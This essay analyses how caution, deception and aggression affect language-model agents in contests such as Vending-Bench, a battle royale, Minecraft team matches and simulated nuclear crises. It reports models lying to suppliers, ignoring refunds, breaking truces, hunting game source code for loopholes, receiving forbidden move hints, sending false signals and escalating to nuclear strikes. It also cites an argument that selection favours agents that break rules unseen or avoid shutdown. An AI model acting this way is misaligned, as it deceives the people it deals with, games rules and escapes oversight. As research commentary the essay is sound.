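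Opus 5 kept the smallest share of its solo earnings, and Opus 5.5, which stayed out of cartels, kept the largest. This doesn't prove that breaking truces reduced earnings, because the rounds had different opponents and only four to six games each. A model might also have broken more truces because it was losing customers. Still, if breaking deals gave a large advantage in the Arena, it would be surprising for Opus 5, which broke them, to keep the smallest share.

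Some of Opus 5's other misconduct could have had little effect on its final balance. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six Arena games, and Sol paid $655. If they received similar numbers of valid refund requests, Opus 5 saved about $108 per game by ignoring them, which is 1.5% of its final balance.

The clearest gains from dishonesty came from lying to suppliers. In one single-player run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its old supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the invented price. Rubinstein's model helps explain why this works, since a buyer with a good alternative can more easily refuse an offer. But the claim was cheap talk, because any buyer would say the same, and a more careful supplier would have asked for proof.

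#### Reluctance to deceive and gullibility

An agent that won't lie gives up gains like the 35 cents a can that the fake soda quote saved. Believing other people's lies was more expensive in these tests. Opus 4.8's membership cost $9,000, as much as a lie like the soda quote would save on about 26,000 cans.

The two traits don't have to go together. GPT-6 Astra has the highest single-player balance of any model Andon Labs has tested, at $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. GPT-6 Sol came second, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for, so its lower score doesn't suggest that it was too scrupulous. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than the other two models in its round and finished last of the three in the Arena, though by less than $200.

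Training a model to be agreeable and to assume good faith may make it both less willing to deceive and easier to deceive, and Opus 4.8 may be an example. The models in the conquest game accepted most deals without a counteroffer, which is also consistent with a general habit of helpfulness. Testing for this link would require running one model under four sets of instructions: with and without permission to deceive, each with and without advice to check what others tell it. In Vending-Bench, that would separate what a model loses by being honest from what it loses by trusting a scam wholesaler.

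## Survival contests and team combat

A vending agent that came second in the Arena still kept the money it had made. In a fight to the last survivor, second place may be worth no more than last, which makes gambles more attractive than their average results would suggest.

### Why a single prize rewards risk

Suppose eleven players compete for the highest score. Safe play always scores 60. Bold play scores 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise scores 0, for an average of 20. A fair draw breaks ties.

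If all eleven play safe, each wins 9.1% of the time. If one of them switches to bold play, it wins 20% of the time, even though its average score falls by two-thirds.

The advantage shrinks as more players gamble, because the successful gamblers share the prize. The table gives one player's chance of winning, with V in percentage points.

| Bold players among the other ten | Chance if safe | Chance if bold | V |
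|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 20.0% | −10.9 |
| 5 | 5.5% | 12.3% | −6.8 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 8.9% | −2.2 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 9.1% | +1.6 |

A lone safe player among ten bold ones wins only if all ten gambles fail, which has probability 0.8^10, or 10.7%. That is slightly better than the player's chance of winning by being bold too. Like yielding in hawk–dove, safe play is advantageous when it is rare, but here it has to be very rare. At equilibrium, ten players are bold and one is safe.

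All of this depends on the prize. Suppose the organiser instead awards 10 points for first place, 7 for second, then 5, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, with nothing for the last three, and tied players share the points for their places. The same choice, for a player whose ten rivals all play safe, then looks like this:

| What counts | Safe | Bold | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Chance of first place | 9.1% | 20% | −10.9 |
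| Placement points | 2.8 | 2.0 | +0.8 |

Because the places below first also earn points, the gamble is no longer worth taking.

### Eleven models, thirty matches

That points scale comes from Liang's battle royale, which also gave 5 points for each kill, 5 for the most valuable player, 3 for the first kill of the match and 1 for an assist. Liang works for OpenRouter, a company that sells access to language models. He chose eleven mid-tier models because including the most expensive ones would have raised the bill from $482 to about $3,000.

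All thirty matches used the same map. Each model picked a landing site, searched for weapons, armour and cars, and tried to be the last one alive. A shrinking safe zone forced the survivors together, and anyone who stayed outside it died. The models chose their own actions every turn and knew each other only by letter labels. Between matches, each could edit two initially empty files, one for its persona and one for notes on the game.

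Twenty-nine matches had a winner. In the other, the zone closed to a single point and killed everyone who was left.

| Model | Wins | Top-three finishes | Kills | Average points | Deaths to the zone | Deaths to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13 | 20 | 30 | 13.1 | 15 | 2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 2 | 14 | 38 | 12.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 11 | 26 | 9.0 | 7 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 7.3 | 8 | 17 |
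| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 2 | 7 | 17 | 6.4 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0 | 6 | 14 | 5.0 | 8 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 8 | 10 | 5.0 | 13 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 3 | 16 | 4.8 | 3 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 4.6 | 4 | 24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 9 | 21 |
| Mistral Small | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2.6 | 7 | 22 |

Liang doesn't list deaths to rivals, but we can calculate them from his other figures, because a model that neither won a match nor died to the zone must have died to a rival. The total is 201, the same as the number of kills.

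#### How Grok won

Luck can't plausibly explain Grok's 13 wins. If every model had an equal chance in each match, the probability of Grok winning that many would be less than one in a million.

Aggression does not clearly explain which models won. GPT 5.4 fired the most shots, did the most damage and killed the most rivals, yet it won only twice. Grok stands out because rivals killed it in only two of thirty matches, while every other model died to rivals at least 15 times. GPT 5.4 Mini ran Grok over with a car in one of those two matches, and GPT 5.4 blew up the car Grok was driving in the other.

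Grok's notes are consistent with this. They include the rule about firing only at a high hit chance, describe Grok as a "fringe predator", and record a match in which it made one kill and took no damage in 156 turns. Grok was willing to strike first, and it used cars to ram people. But ramming accounts for at most eight of its 30 kills, because the whole series had only ten kills by car and GPT 5.4 Mini made at least two of them. In terms of the four kinds of caution, Grok seems to have avoided risk and waited for good shots but shown no interest in truces.

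Grok finished in the top three in two-thirds of its matches, unlike the gambler in the eleven-player example, who comes last four times out of five. It was probably just better at this game than the other players, and the reasons may include positioning and note-taking as well as temperament.

The notes alone are weak evidence, though. GPT 5.4 wrote itself the advice "Survive first; a living agent keeps choices", a fair summary of option value, but it then fought more than any other agent.

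#### Points, kills and wins

GPT 5.4 won only two matches, but it may have been playing for points rather than wins, and its average score was within 0.9 points of Grok's. In one match that Grok won, GPT 5.4 made five kills, including the first, which earned it at least 28 points, while first place was worth 10. A model playing for points would therefore have good reason to hunt. The models apparently knew how the scoring worked, since Grok mentioned the 5 points for a kill in its reasoning.

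If only kills counted, Liang's figures would put Grok second and Sonnet fourth, although he suggests Grok would drop to the middle of the table. The models might have played differently under that rule.

He describes DeepSeek as a model that stayed safe and picked easy fights, citing its three zone deaths, the fewest of any model. But a model can't die to the zone if a rival kills it first, and rivals killed DeepSeek 27 times, more often than they killed any other model. It reached the top three only three times. DeepSeek may have tried to stay safe, but it didn't succeed, so its lack of wins is weak evidence about whether safe play can work. An average model would also win none of 29 matches about 6% of the time.

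The landing sites give a slightly better test of avoiding risk. Models landed at the Farmhouse Cluster, the most popular site, 91 times and won 4.4% of those matches. They landed at the Warehouse 23 times and won 21.7%. Liang explains this by saying that survivors of a crowded landing come away better armed, but the Warehouse was one of the least crowded sites, so avoiding the crowd may have been the better policy. Stronger models may also have happened to prefer the Warehouse, and its win rate is based on only five wins.

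### Did being helpful cost Sonnet wins?

An "alignment tax" is the performance a model loses because its developer trained it to be careful and helpful. Liang thinks he saw this loss in Sonnet. In the eighth match, Sonnet had proposed an alliance four times by turn 50. It also told all the other players where a sniper was and volunteered to join an attack on the sniper. Nobody answered. In another match, it announced "Nothing personal E" to a rival and then didn't shoot. Liang traces this to training that rewards polite and cooperative replies, and he attributes Grok's success partly to having fewer such "brakes".

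Sonnet's politeness doesn't seem to have hurt its results. It had 5 of the 29 wins, the second most of any model, and an equal share would have been 2.6. A given model would get five or more wins by luck alone about 12% of the time, so this isn't good evidence that Sonnet was above average, but it doesn't suggest that Sonnet was weak either.

Liang also cites Sonnet's eight zone deaths and its seven matches without a kill. The average model had nine zone deaths, and Grok had 15. Sonnet made 22 kills, compared with an average of 18. Since it played thirty matches, at least eight of them, not seven, must have had no kill. Most models had many matches without a kill, because models averaged only about 0.6 kills per match.

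If Anthropic's training in particular were a handicap, it would probably have hurt Claude Haiku's results too. The two Claude models won seven matches between them, compared with nine in total for the eight models other than Claude and Grok.

None of this rules out an alignment tax, which is the difference between Sonnet's results and what the same model would have achieved with less cooperative training. A more ruthless Sonnet might have won eight matches instead of five. Sonnet's notes do record some hesitation. The entry for the first match, in which it came last, includes the word "Paralysis", and the second entry gives a hit rate of 0%. But by the end of the series, its notes were mostly reminders to move sooner when the zone closed. A model could move too late and miss shots without any reluctance to harm its rivals.

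#### Whether asking for a truce makes sense

Truces can make sense even in a game that only one player can win. Suppose three equally good players are left, so each has a 33% chance of winning. If two of them avoid fighting each other until they have eliminated the third, and they succeed 80% of the time, each of the two has a 40% chance of winning. The truce raises their chances by nearly 7 percentage points each and lowers the third player's to 20%.

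But asking can hurt a player's chances if it tells everyone where the player is. Suppose revealing its position lowers a player's chance by 2 percentage points, and let a be the probability that somebody accepts. Then asking changes the player's chance by V = 6.7a − 2 percentage points, which is positive only if a is above about 30%. In the matches that Liang describes in detail, nobody accepted Sonnet's offers.

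So the first few offers may have been a reasonable way to find out what the other models were like. Continuing to make them after repeated silence was harder to justify, and Liang's reading seems strongest here. An agent that kept better track of its rivals' replies could have stopped announcing its location while staying just as willing to cooperate.

Even this disadvantage is uncertain. In the 27th match, Sonnet was still unarmed on turn 12 and asked whether anyone had spare equipment. Its rivals attacked it instead, but it found a weapon on turn 37 and won.

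#### What a proper test would take

No matches compared more and less cautious versions of the same model. An experiment could do this by running Sonnet from the same starting positions with two prompts, one that lets it propose truces and one that forbids it from doing so. Reliably detecting a rise in its win rate from 17% to 30% would take roughly 160 matches with each prompt, or around $5,000 in total at about $16 a match.

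The experimenter would also have to clear the memory files or keep them fixed. Liang's models carried their notes from one match to the next, so an early win could shape every later match, and thirty matches provide less evidence than thirty independent ones would. He calls thirty the minimum for a useful result. *Agent Island*, a winner-take-all game of cooperation, conflict and persuasion, has a much larger sample of 999 games among 49 models, and its ranking method estimates the uncertainty in each model's skill. GPT-5.5 came first by a wide margin. A larger sample improves the ranking, but it wouldn't by itself show which trait produced it.

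OpenRouter has a commercial interest in the comparison too. Liang emphasises that Grok cost $0.97 per win and Sonnet $26.78, and he proposes a service that would choose the best model for each customer's task. He doesn't conclude that training models to be careful is a mistake, and he would want Grok in a tournament but Claude in a house with children. Preferring Claude in the house is sensible, but the battle royale didn't test how either model behaves around children.

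### Ten against ten

Civ50 also ran team matches between ten agents running GPT-6.1 Sol and ten running Claude Opus 5.5. In Bed Wars, a Minecraft game, each team guards its own bed and tries to destroy the other team's. Under the usual rules, players who die come back as long as their bed is intact, so dying has little consequence until the bed is destroyed, after which it is permanent. A team also can't win by defending alone, because it has to destroy the other team's bed before it can eliminate anyone for good.

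GPT won six Bed Wars matches and Claude won three, according to Xataka's *Pusieron a unos agentes de IA a jugar al Minecraft*. In Mindustry, a strategy game that mixes combat with tower defence, GPT won six of seven. If the teams were equally good, GPT would win at least six of nine matches about 25% of the time, and at least six of seven about 6% of the time. The Bed Wars score on its own is therefore weak evidence that GPT was the better side, and the Mindustry score is somewhat stronger evidence.

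GPT's agents made more aggressive and elaborate plans in Bed Wars, while Claude's were more defensive. The teams also differed in several other ways, so it isn't clear that aggression decided the outcome.

#### The tool that stopped working

During Bed Wars, a tool fault prevented the agents from breaking blocks. Tom's Hardware reports that the GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible.

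Some of Claude's apparent caution may have come from misdiagnosing the fault. A bed in Minecraft is a block, and players usually wall it in with other blocks. An agent that believes it can't break anything has no way to attack the bed, so it might as well defend.

The Claude agents also gave up on a question they could have investigated further. Trying another tool or block, or asking whether a teammate had succeeded, would have been a more useful form of caution. It isn't clear how many of the nine rounds the fault affected.

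#### A hive and a democracy

In Mindustry, the researchers focus more on the agents' organisation. They describe the GPT agents as acting like a hive, and the Claude agents as having one leader and making decisions roughly democratically.

In a fast game, opponents keep acting while a team takes time to agree. If ten agents need decisions at the same moment and their leader takes 30 seconds over each one, the last agent waits five minutes. Agents that decide for themselves can all start at once. Without a leader, two agents may do the same job or get in each other's way, but good communication reduces these problems. Xataka reports that in Bed Wars the GPT agents wrote to each other in heavily abbreviated commands and used scripts to automate parts of their attack, while the Claude agents communicated more formally.

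Seeking agreement within its own team was probably the kind of caution that hurt Claude most in Mindustry. This is unrelated to reluctance to harm an opponent, so even a ruthless team could lose because of it.

GPT's advantage in teamwork may come from practice. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. This training doesn't guarantee efficient teamwork, since GPT-6.1 Sol was also the model that got stuck in committees in Civ50. A clear enemy may have made it easier for the agents to agree on what to do.

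#### Skill and loopholes

GPT-6.1 Sol may also be better at strategy games in general. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave each model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, then tested the program against ones written by people. GPT-6.1 Sol came second, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The models had no teammates and could not offer a truce. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest opponents, which again has more to do with gathering information than with aggression.

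This ranking has not always held. In LLM Skirmish, an earlier contest in which models write code for one-on-one strategy battles, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 85 wins and 15 losses, ahead of GPT 5.2. Any effect Anthropic's training has on a model's manners did not stop Opus 4.5 from winning a zero-sum game.

GPT's wins in the team matches may have another cause. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), which summarises a ZDNet report, mentions that GPT agents looked for the games' source code to gain an advantage and Claude agents didn't. If the GPT agents found something useful, part of the result reflects a willingness to exploit loopholes. The summary doesn't say how much they gained.

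The researchers published their software, so anyone could run experiments to distinguish between these explanations. A good first step would be to repair the tool and play Claude against Claude, with one team told to attack early and the other to defend. A second series could give both teams the same attacking plan but require only one to vote on its decisions.

### Contests that careful play won

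Soon after the team matches, Claude Opus 5.5 beat a different OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, six games to none in the fighting game Mortal Kombat II. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) describes how a YouTube channel set up the contest. The game paused five times a second until both models had chosen their next moves, so a model lost nothing by thinking longer.

Claude prepared for about twice as long as its opponent. It discovered, for example, that one of its best punches failed after a crouching block because the game first required a short plain crouch. Claude was far ahead in the last exchange of the final game. It kept blocking until its opponent finished a series of kicks, then countered and won. The player who ran the contest attributes the result to how the models played and probably to how much they trained.

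All twelve of Claude's round wins were knockouts, and the first two took under 20 seconds each, so it wasn't passive. It wasn't scrupulous about the rules either. The organisers threw out an earlier attempt at the final because Claude's program was suggesting moves to the model, which was supposed to choose them by itself. GPT had no such help. This differs from the team matches, where ClawBeat reports that GPT looked for loopholes and Claude left them alone.

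A strong defence also won a football tournament for language models. According to *Stratix Cup Season 1 Semifinals and Final*, an account by LayerLens, a company that evaluates AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 went unbeaten and conceded no goals in its three group matches. It won the final 1–0 with a goal in the 90th minute against GPT-5.5, which had scored eight goals in its semifinal against Grok. The margin of victory doesn't matter in a knockout match, so a team that rarely concedes can win without taking many risks.

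Poker at a cash table comes closer to the "average score" row of the eleven-player example, because every player keeps what it wins and there is no extra prize for coming first. In a 2025 contest, nine models each started with $100,000 and played thousands of hands over five days. TechRadar's *OpenAI slår Google, Meta og Grok i pokerturnering kun basert på AI* reports that OpenAI's o3 won $36,691 with the most consistent play. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with $33,641 and Grok third with $28,796, while Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire stake. Most of the models were too aggressive and kept betting on hands they should have folded.

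## Deadlines and escalation in simulated crises

A known end lowers the value of restraint in two ways. It leaves a partner less time to repay good behaviour, which is why many players defect in the last round of a repeated dilemma. It also means that an agent that is behind, like a team losing late in a football final, can't keep waiting for its position to improve.

### Falling behind as time runs out

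Suppose an agent is two points behind. Each careful turn moves the score one point for or against it, with equal probability. The agent can instead stake the whole game on one gamble with a 25% chance of winning. A coin toss decides a tied game.

| Turns left | Chance of winning if it gambles now | Chance if it is careful now and can gamble later | V, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 35.9% | +10.9 |
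| 3 | 25% | 31.3% | +6.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0% | −25 |

An agent that is behind benefits from waiting early on, because it may catch up by careful play and can still gamble later if it doesn't. On the last turn, it can no longer wait. An agent that plays well can therefore look patient for most of the game and then do something drastic, which will surprise a rival that judges it by its past behavior.

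### Striking first out of fear

An agent may also attack because it expects to be attacked. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could start a war between two sides that both prefer peace. His example is an armed householder who comes face to face with an armed burglar. Each might shoot only because he thinks the other is about to.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) assigns each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 for a simultaneous attack and −0.5 for being attacked by surprise. If P is the chance that the other side attacks, the average payoff is (1 − P) − 0.5P for restraint and 0.5(1 − P) for attacking. The advantage of restraint over attacking, V, is therefore 0.5 − P, so restraint is better as long as P is below 50%.

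Schelling finds that between calculating players, each side's fear of attack doesn't add to the other's. Suppose both sides know that each has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake. Neither chance is high enough to make the other side strike first, and both can see this, so neither has anything further to fear. But if one side's chance is 60%, the other should attack, and the first side, seeing that, should attack too. War becomes certain once the risk is even slightly above the threshold at which the other side should strike first.

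Fear builds up if people shoot from nervousness instead of calculation. It can also build up through warning systems, because a side that feels threatened may set its system to react to weaker evidence. This makes a false alarm more likely and gives the other side a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

A long future can make restraint harder in these crises, although it supports cooperation in the repeated dilemma. Suppose the reward for peace comes only once, at the end, and the other side has a 5% chance of attacking by mistake on each turn. The total risk passes 50% after 14 turns, and in a game that long the player with the first move should attack at once. One remedy is to make surprise attacks less likely to succeed. If they worked only half the time, the risk needed to justify attacking first would rise from 50% to 75%, so a country could gain by paying to improve its enemy's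 warning system.

### Telling agents when the game will end

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how knowing a game's length affected the agents, while changing little else. In each period, two copies of a model chose to attack or do nothing. The game ended at the first attack or after ten periods. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents were told in one version only that the number of periods was unknown, and in another that there were exactly ten.

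| Version | Games that ended in war (of 80) | Wars that began in period 1 | Wars in which more than one agent attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown end | 52 | 51 | 27 |
| Known end | 80 | 60 | 52 |
| Unknown end, public messages | 34 | 33 | 7 |
| Unknown end, three agents | 65 | 59 | 51 |

When the agents knew when the game would end, war broke out in every game. Anthropic's Sonnet went from no wars in 20 games to wars in all 20. Chupilkin concludes that knowing the end made the agents start wars earlier, rather than rush to attack in the last period. Consistent with this, only one war began in period 10, but most of the additional wars began after period 1, when the agents had already kept the peace for a while.

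The agents often justified attacking by reasoning backward from the last period, but the prompt didn't give them enough information for that argument. Suppose the payoffs are those of Skyrms's dilemma (4 for a one-sided attack, 3 for peace, 2 for a mutual attack) and add up over the periods. In period nine, attacking a peaceful partner earns 4 and ends the game, while waiting earns 5 in total, 3 in that period and 2 from a mutual attack in period ten. Keeping the peace until the last period is then an equilibrium. If the payoffs are instead 5, 3 and 1, it isn't, because attacking in period nine earns 5 and waiting earns 4. The agents knew only the ranking of the payoffs, which is the same in both cases, so some of them may have been repeating a textbook argument without checking that it applied.

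The messages had an effect consistent with Schelling's theory. They cut wars in which both agents struck from 27 to 7, while one-sided wars went from 25 to 27. Talk may have calmed agents that feared an attack without restraining those that wanted to exploit a peaceful partner. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" a period in advance, to rule out surprise.

The first attack ended the game in this experiment, so no agent could fall behind. The second effect of a deadline can appear only in a longer contest.

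### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Researchers have tested language models in simulated military crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an experiment in which five models played eight nations over 14 simulated days. All five models were prone to sudden escalation. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a longer contest with newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

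In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted each other's next move and then chose their own moves simultaneously. They also signaled what they intended to do, and these signals could be false.

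The models picked from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a hidden number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Returning to the start line was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, and a first limited nuclear strike was 450. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory, and it gained more when the difference was larger. A five-point lead in territory won the game outright.

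Any move at 125 or above, where nuclear signalling begins, had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

Nine games ran for up to 40 turns with no other deadline. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. These are the results without the three games in which a model played itself:

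| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

#### How rivals used GPT-5.2's restraint

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 announced mild moves and usually carried them out. Its average move was 78, within the range of conventional fighting, compared with 187 for Claude. It also tended to overestimate its rivals' restraint. Because territory went to whoever escalated further, its mild play almost guaranteed that it would lose territory.

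GPT-5.2's rivals noticed its repeated retreats. Claude wrote that the retreats undermined GPT-5.2's threats, and escalated accordingly. At the lower levels, when little was at stake, Claude's signals matched its moves 84% of the time. Once it moved into the range of 200 to 500, its actions went beyond its signals 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, but Claude's notes suggest it was deliberate.

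GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats over the tournament, compared with Claude's 34, but it seldom carried them out, and the other models learned to treat them as empty.

#### What happened near the deadline

With a deadline, GPT-5.2's average move rose from 78 to 200, and its typical peak in a game rose from 175 to 900. Claude's and Gemini's averages hardly changed.

In a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It noted that there was "no future turn to recover", made a limited nuclear strike and won. In a standoff with a 12-turn limit, Claude led by nearly four points on turn 11. It took an earlier empty threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright. In a third game, against Gemini, GPT-5.2 was restrained for 18 turns and then launched a broad nuclear campaign on the nineteenth.

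These moves look like the last-turn gamble in the two-point example. They don't require a plan to deceive, since an agent that waits as long as waiting is worthwhile will still gain a reputation for patience. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built its reputation on purpose. But the pattern doesn't cover every case. Half of the deadline games ended well before the limit, and GPT-5.2 won one of them on turn five of a possible fifteen.

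Claude could do the same. On turn 40 of a supposedly open-ended game against GPT-5.2, it described its position as catastrophic and signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward, but instead made a strategic nuclear threat and won. The models knew about the 40-turn maximum, so even the open-ended games had a distant deadline.

### Threats, first moves and withdrawal

Payne counted 285 conditional threats. The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held or raised its level of escalation after the other 73%. After an actual nuclear strike, the other side de-escalated in 4 of 28 cases. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the 73% includes rivals that only held their level. Judging the effect of threats also requires knowing how often a side de-escalated without being threatened. Threats worked to some extent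 if that rate was 15%, for example, but backfired if it was 40%.

Schelling thought that a threat could work by creating a risk that neither side fully controls, like rocking a boat that both people are sitting in. In Payne's simulation, a model that chose the last warning before all-out war created such a risk, because it had a 5 to 15% chance of starting the war by accident. But the risk wasn't really shared, because a side that launched an all-out strike alone could win. The rules counted a strike as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn.

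Being the aggressor made little measurable difference to who won. The side Payne assigned that role won 10 of the 18 games between different models, which he calls a modest advantage. But a side with even odds in each game would win at least 10 of 18 about 41% of the time. The aggressor had a more forceful role but did not move first, because both sides moved simultaneously.

No model chose one of the eight options below zero, which ran from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest option they chose was returning to the start line, which they did 45 times (6.9% of moves). Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to concede.

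A simpler explanation is that the scoring gave an agent trying to win almost no reason to concede. A concession gave up more territory than staying at zero did, and the other side gave nothing in exchange. The prompts also discouraged concessions, for example by including a warning that backing down would lead one ally after another to defect. The result shows that the models didn't put peace ahead of winning when the instructions stressed winning. It provides little evidence about whether they would accept a compromise that was worth something to them.

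### How much of the reversal was the deadline

With so few games, a swing as large as GPT-5.2's would happen by chance about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference, and the same is true of Claude's. The two swings also aren't independent evidence, because both include the games those models played against each other. Claude won all three of those games when they were open-ended, and GPT-5.2 won all three when they had deadlines. GPT-5.2's mix of opponents also changed, since it played Claude in three of its four open-ended games but only three of its eight deadline games.

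A bigger problem is that the scenarios differed in much more than whether they had a deadline. The open-ended ones were about alliances and the rise and fall of powers. One deadline scenario included the instruction that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another suggested that all options must be considered when the regime's survival was at stake. A model that escalated in these games may have been responding to this wording rather than to the deadline.

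Of the four deadline scenarios, the mineral-rights game best isolates the deadline's effect, because its prompt mentions neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its mineral-rights games and won both. Payne also mentions that in earlier rounds, without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when the prompt urged a first strike, though he gives no figures. Together with Chupilkin's experiment, these results make it fairly likely that the deadline itself mattered, but Payne's tournament can't show how much.

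Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to training in which people rate a model's answers, and thinks that such training sets a high threshold for escalation that a deadline can overcome. This is possible, but a player with no scruples would also wait until the deadline was near and then gamble, if it was better at recognizing that a game was about to end than at gaining an advantage in the middle.

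The accidents also distort the record. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents only made moves more aggressive. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less aggressive move, which an accident then escalated. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately. Payne acknowledges this, yet the paper still describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far. Some minor figures also conflict. For example, one note says Claude won a deadline game against GPT-5.2, which contradicts the 3–0 record.

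Newer models have since replaced all three. Later work has so far varied factors other than the deadline. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English and tests whether models show more restraint in other languages, while *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to proliferation and arms control. The deadline result still needs a direct replication, in which current models play each scenario with and without a time limit.

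### Winning a game that nobody should want to win

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* leads with the finding that nuclear threats occurred in 95% of the scenarios. According to Payne, 95% of games also included at least one nuclear strike. Strikes were much rarer per move, making up no more than 11% of any model's actions according to the forum post, including actions that accidents had escalated into strikes.

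Even so, Claude, the most successful model over the whole tournament, used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games. Payne's scoring counted who held the territory but not how many people survived. In the two-point example, suppose that winning is worth 100 and that the last-turn gamble is a nuclear strike, which does damage D whether or not it succeeds. Gambling is then worth 25 − D and accepting defeat is worth 0, so V = D − 25. Payne's rules in effect set D close to zero, but with any realistic value, a losing leader does best to accept defeat.

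The game that GPT-5.2 played against itself probably had the best outcome of the tournament for the fictional populations. It lasted all 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, and one side finished about half a point behind. The game doesn't appear in any model's win record. When two copies of Claude played each other, they reached nuclear weapons by turn four and a knockout by turn seven.

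Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games show how language models behave, not how human leaders would. They suspect that models escalate partly because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length but has little on how to tolerate defeat. A test could use the same models but change the scoring so that a side loses more points for each nuclear strike it launches than the territory is worth. If the models still refused to concede, the scoring could no longer explain their refusal.

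## Does competition weed out careful agents?

Researchers who run a simulated crisis can change its scoring, but nobody sets the scoring in a market, where companies may copy whichever agents do well. If careful agents do worse, they could become rare without anyone intending it.

Hendrycks (2023) makes an argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Things without genes can meet these conditions. Web browsers do, for example, since Chrome spread and its rivals now imitate it. AI agents would meet them too, because companies adapt agents to different jobs, build new versions on old ones and copy what sells.

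Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, and can also break the law when that would be useful and nobody would notice. Hendrycks expects agents like the second to do better in general, and companies that refuse to use them to become less competitive.

Applied to caution, the argument has three premises:

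1. Caution lowers an agent's success in competition.
2. Developers and users keep and copy the agents that succeed.
3. Nothing else rewards caution enough to offset this.

Careful agents therefore become rarer, even if nobody prefers reckless agents and the disadvantage is small. Suppose 90% of agents are careful, and each leaves 5% fewer copies per generation than a bolder one. Careful agents become a minority after 43 generations and make up 5% after 100. With a disadvantage of 1%, they become a minority after 219 generations, but Hendrycks points out that AI generations could be very short.

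However, a small advantage elsewhere can reverse this result. If careful agents get 6% more copies because customers trust them, this slightly more than cancels their 5% disadvantage, and they keep their majority. The result therefore depends a good deal on the third premise.

Hendrycks's claim is about selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. A selfish agent in this sense can still be cautious in some ways. For example, he expects selection to favour agents that avoid being shut down, which is a way of avoiding risk. His argument applies more directly to agents that won't strike first or that ask before acting. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument but draws heavily on his paper, so it adds little independent support.

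### Caution doesn't always lower success

The first premise is false as a general rule. Avoiding risk works better over a long run that a single failure would end. Rivals killed the winner of the battle royale less often than any other model. In Vending-Bench, the model that broke the most truces earned the least relative to what it earned alone. In the evolutionary tournaments, a cooperative model died out only when matches were very short. Boldness has the advantage when only first place counts or the contest is about to end, and perhaps when other people bear part of the risk, as they do with robotaxis.

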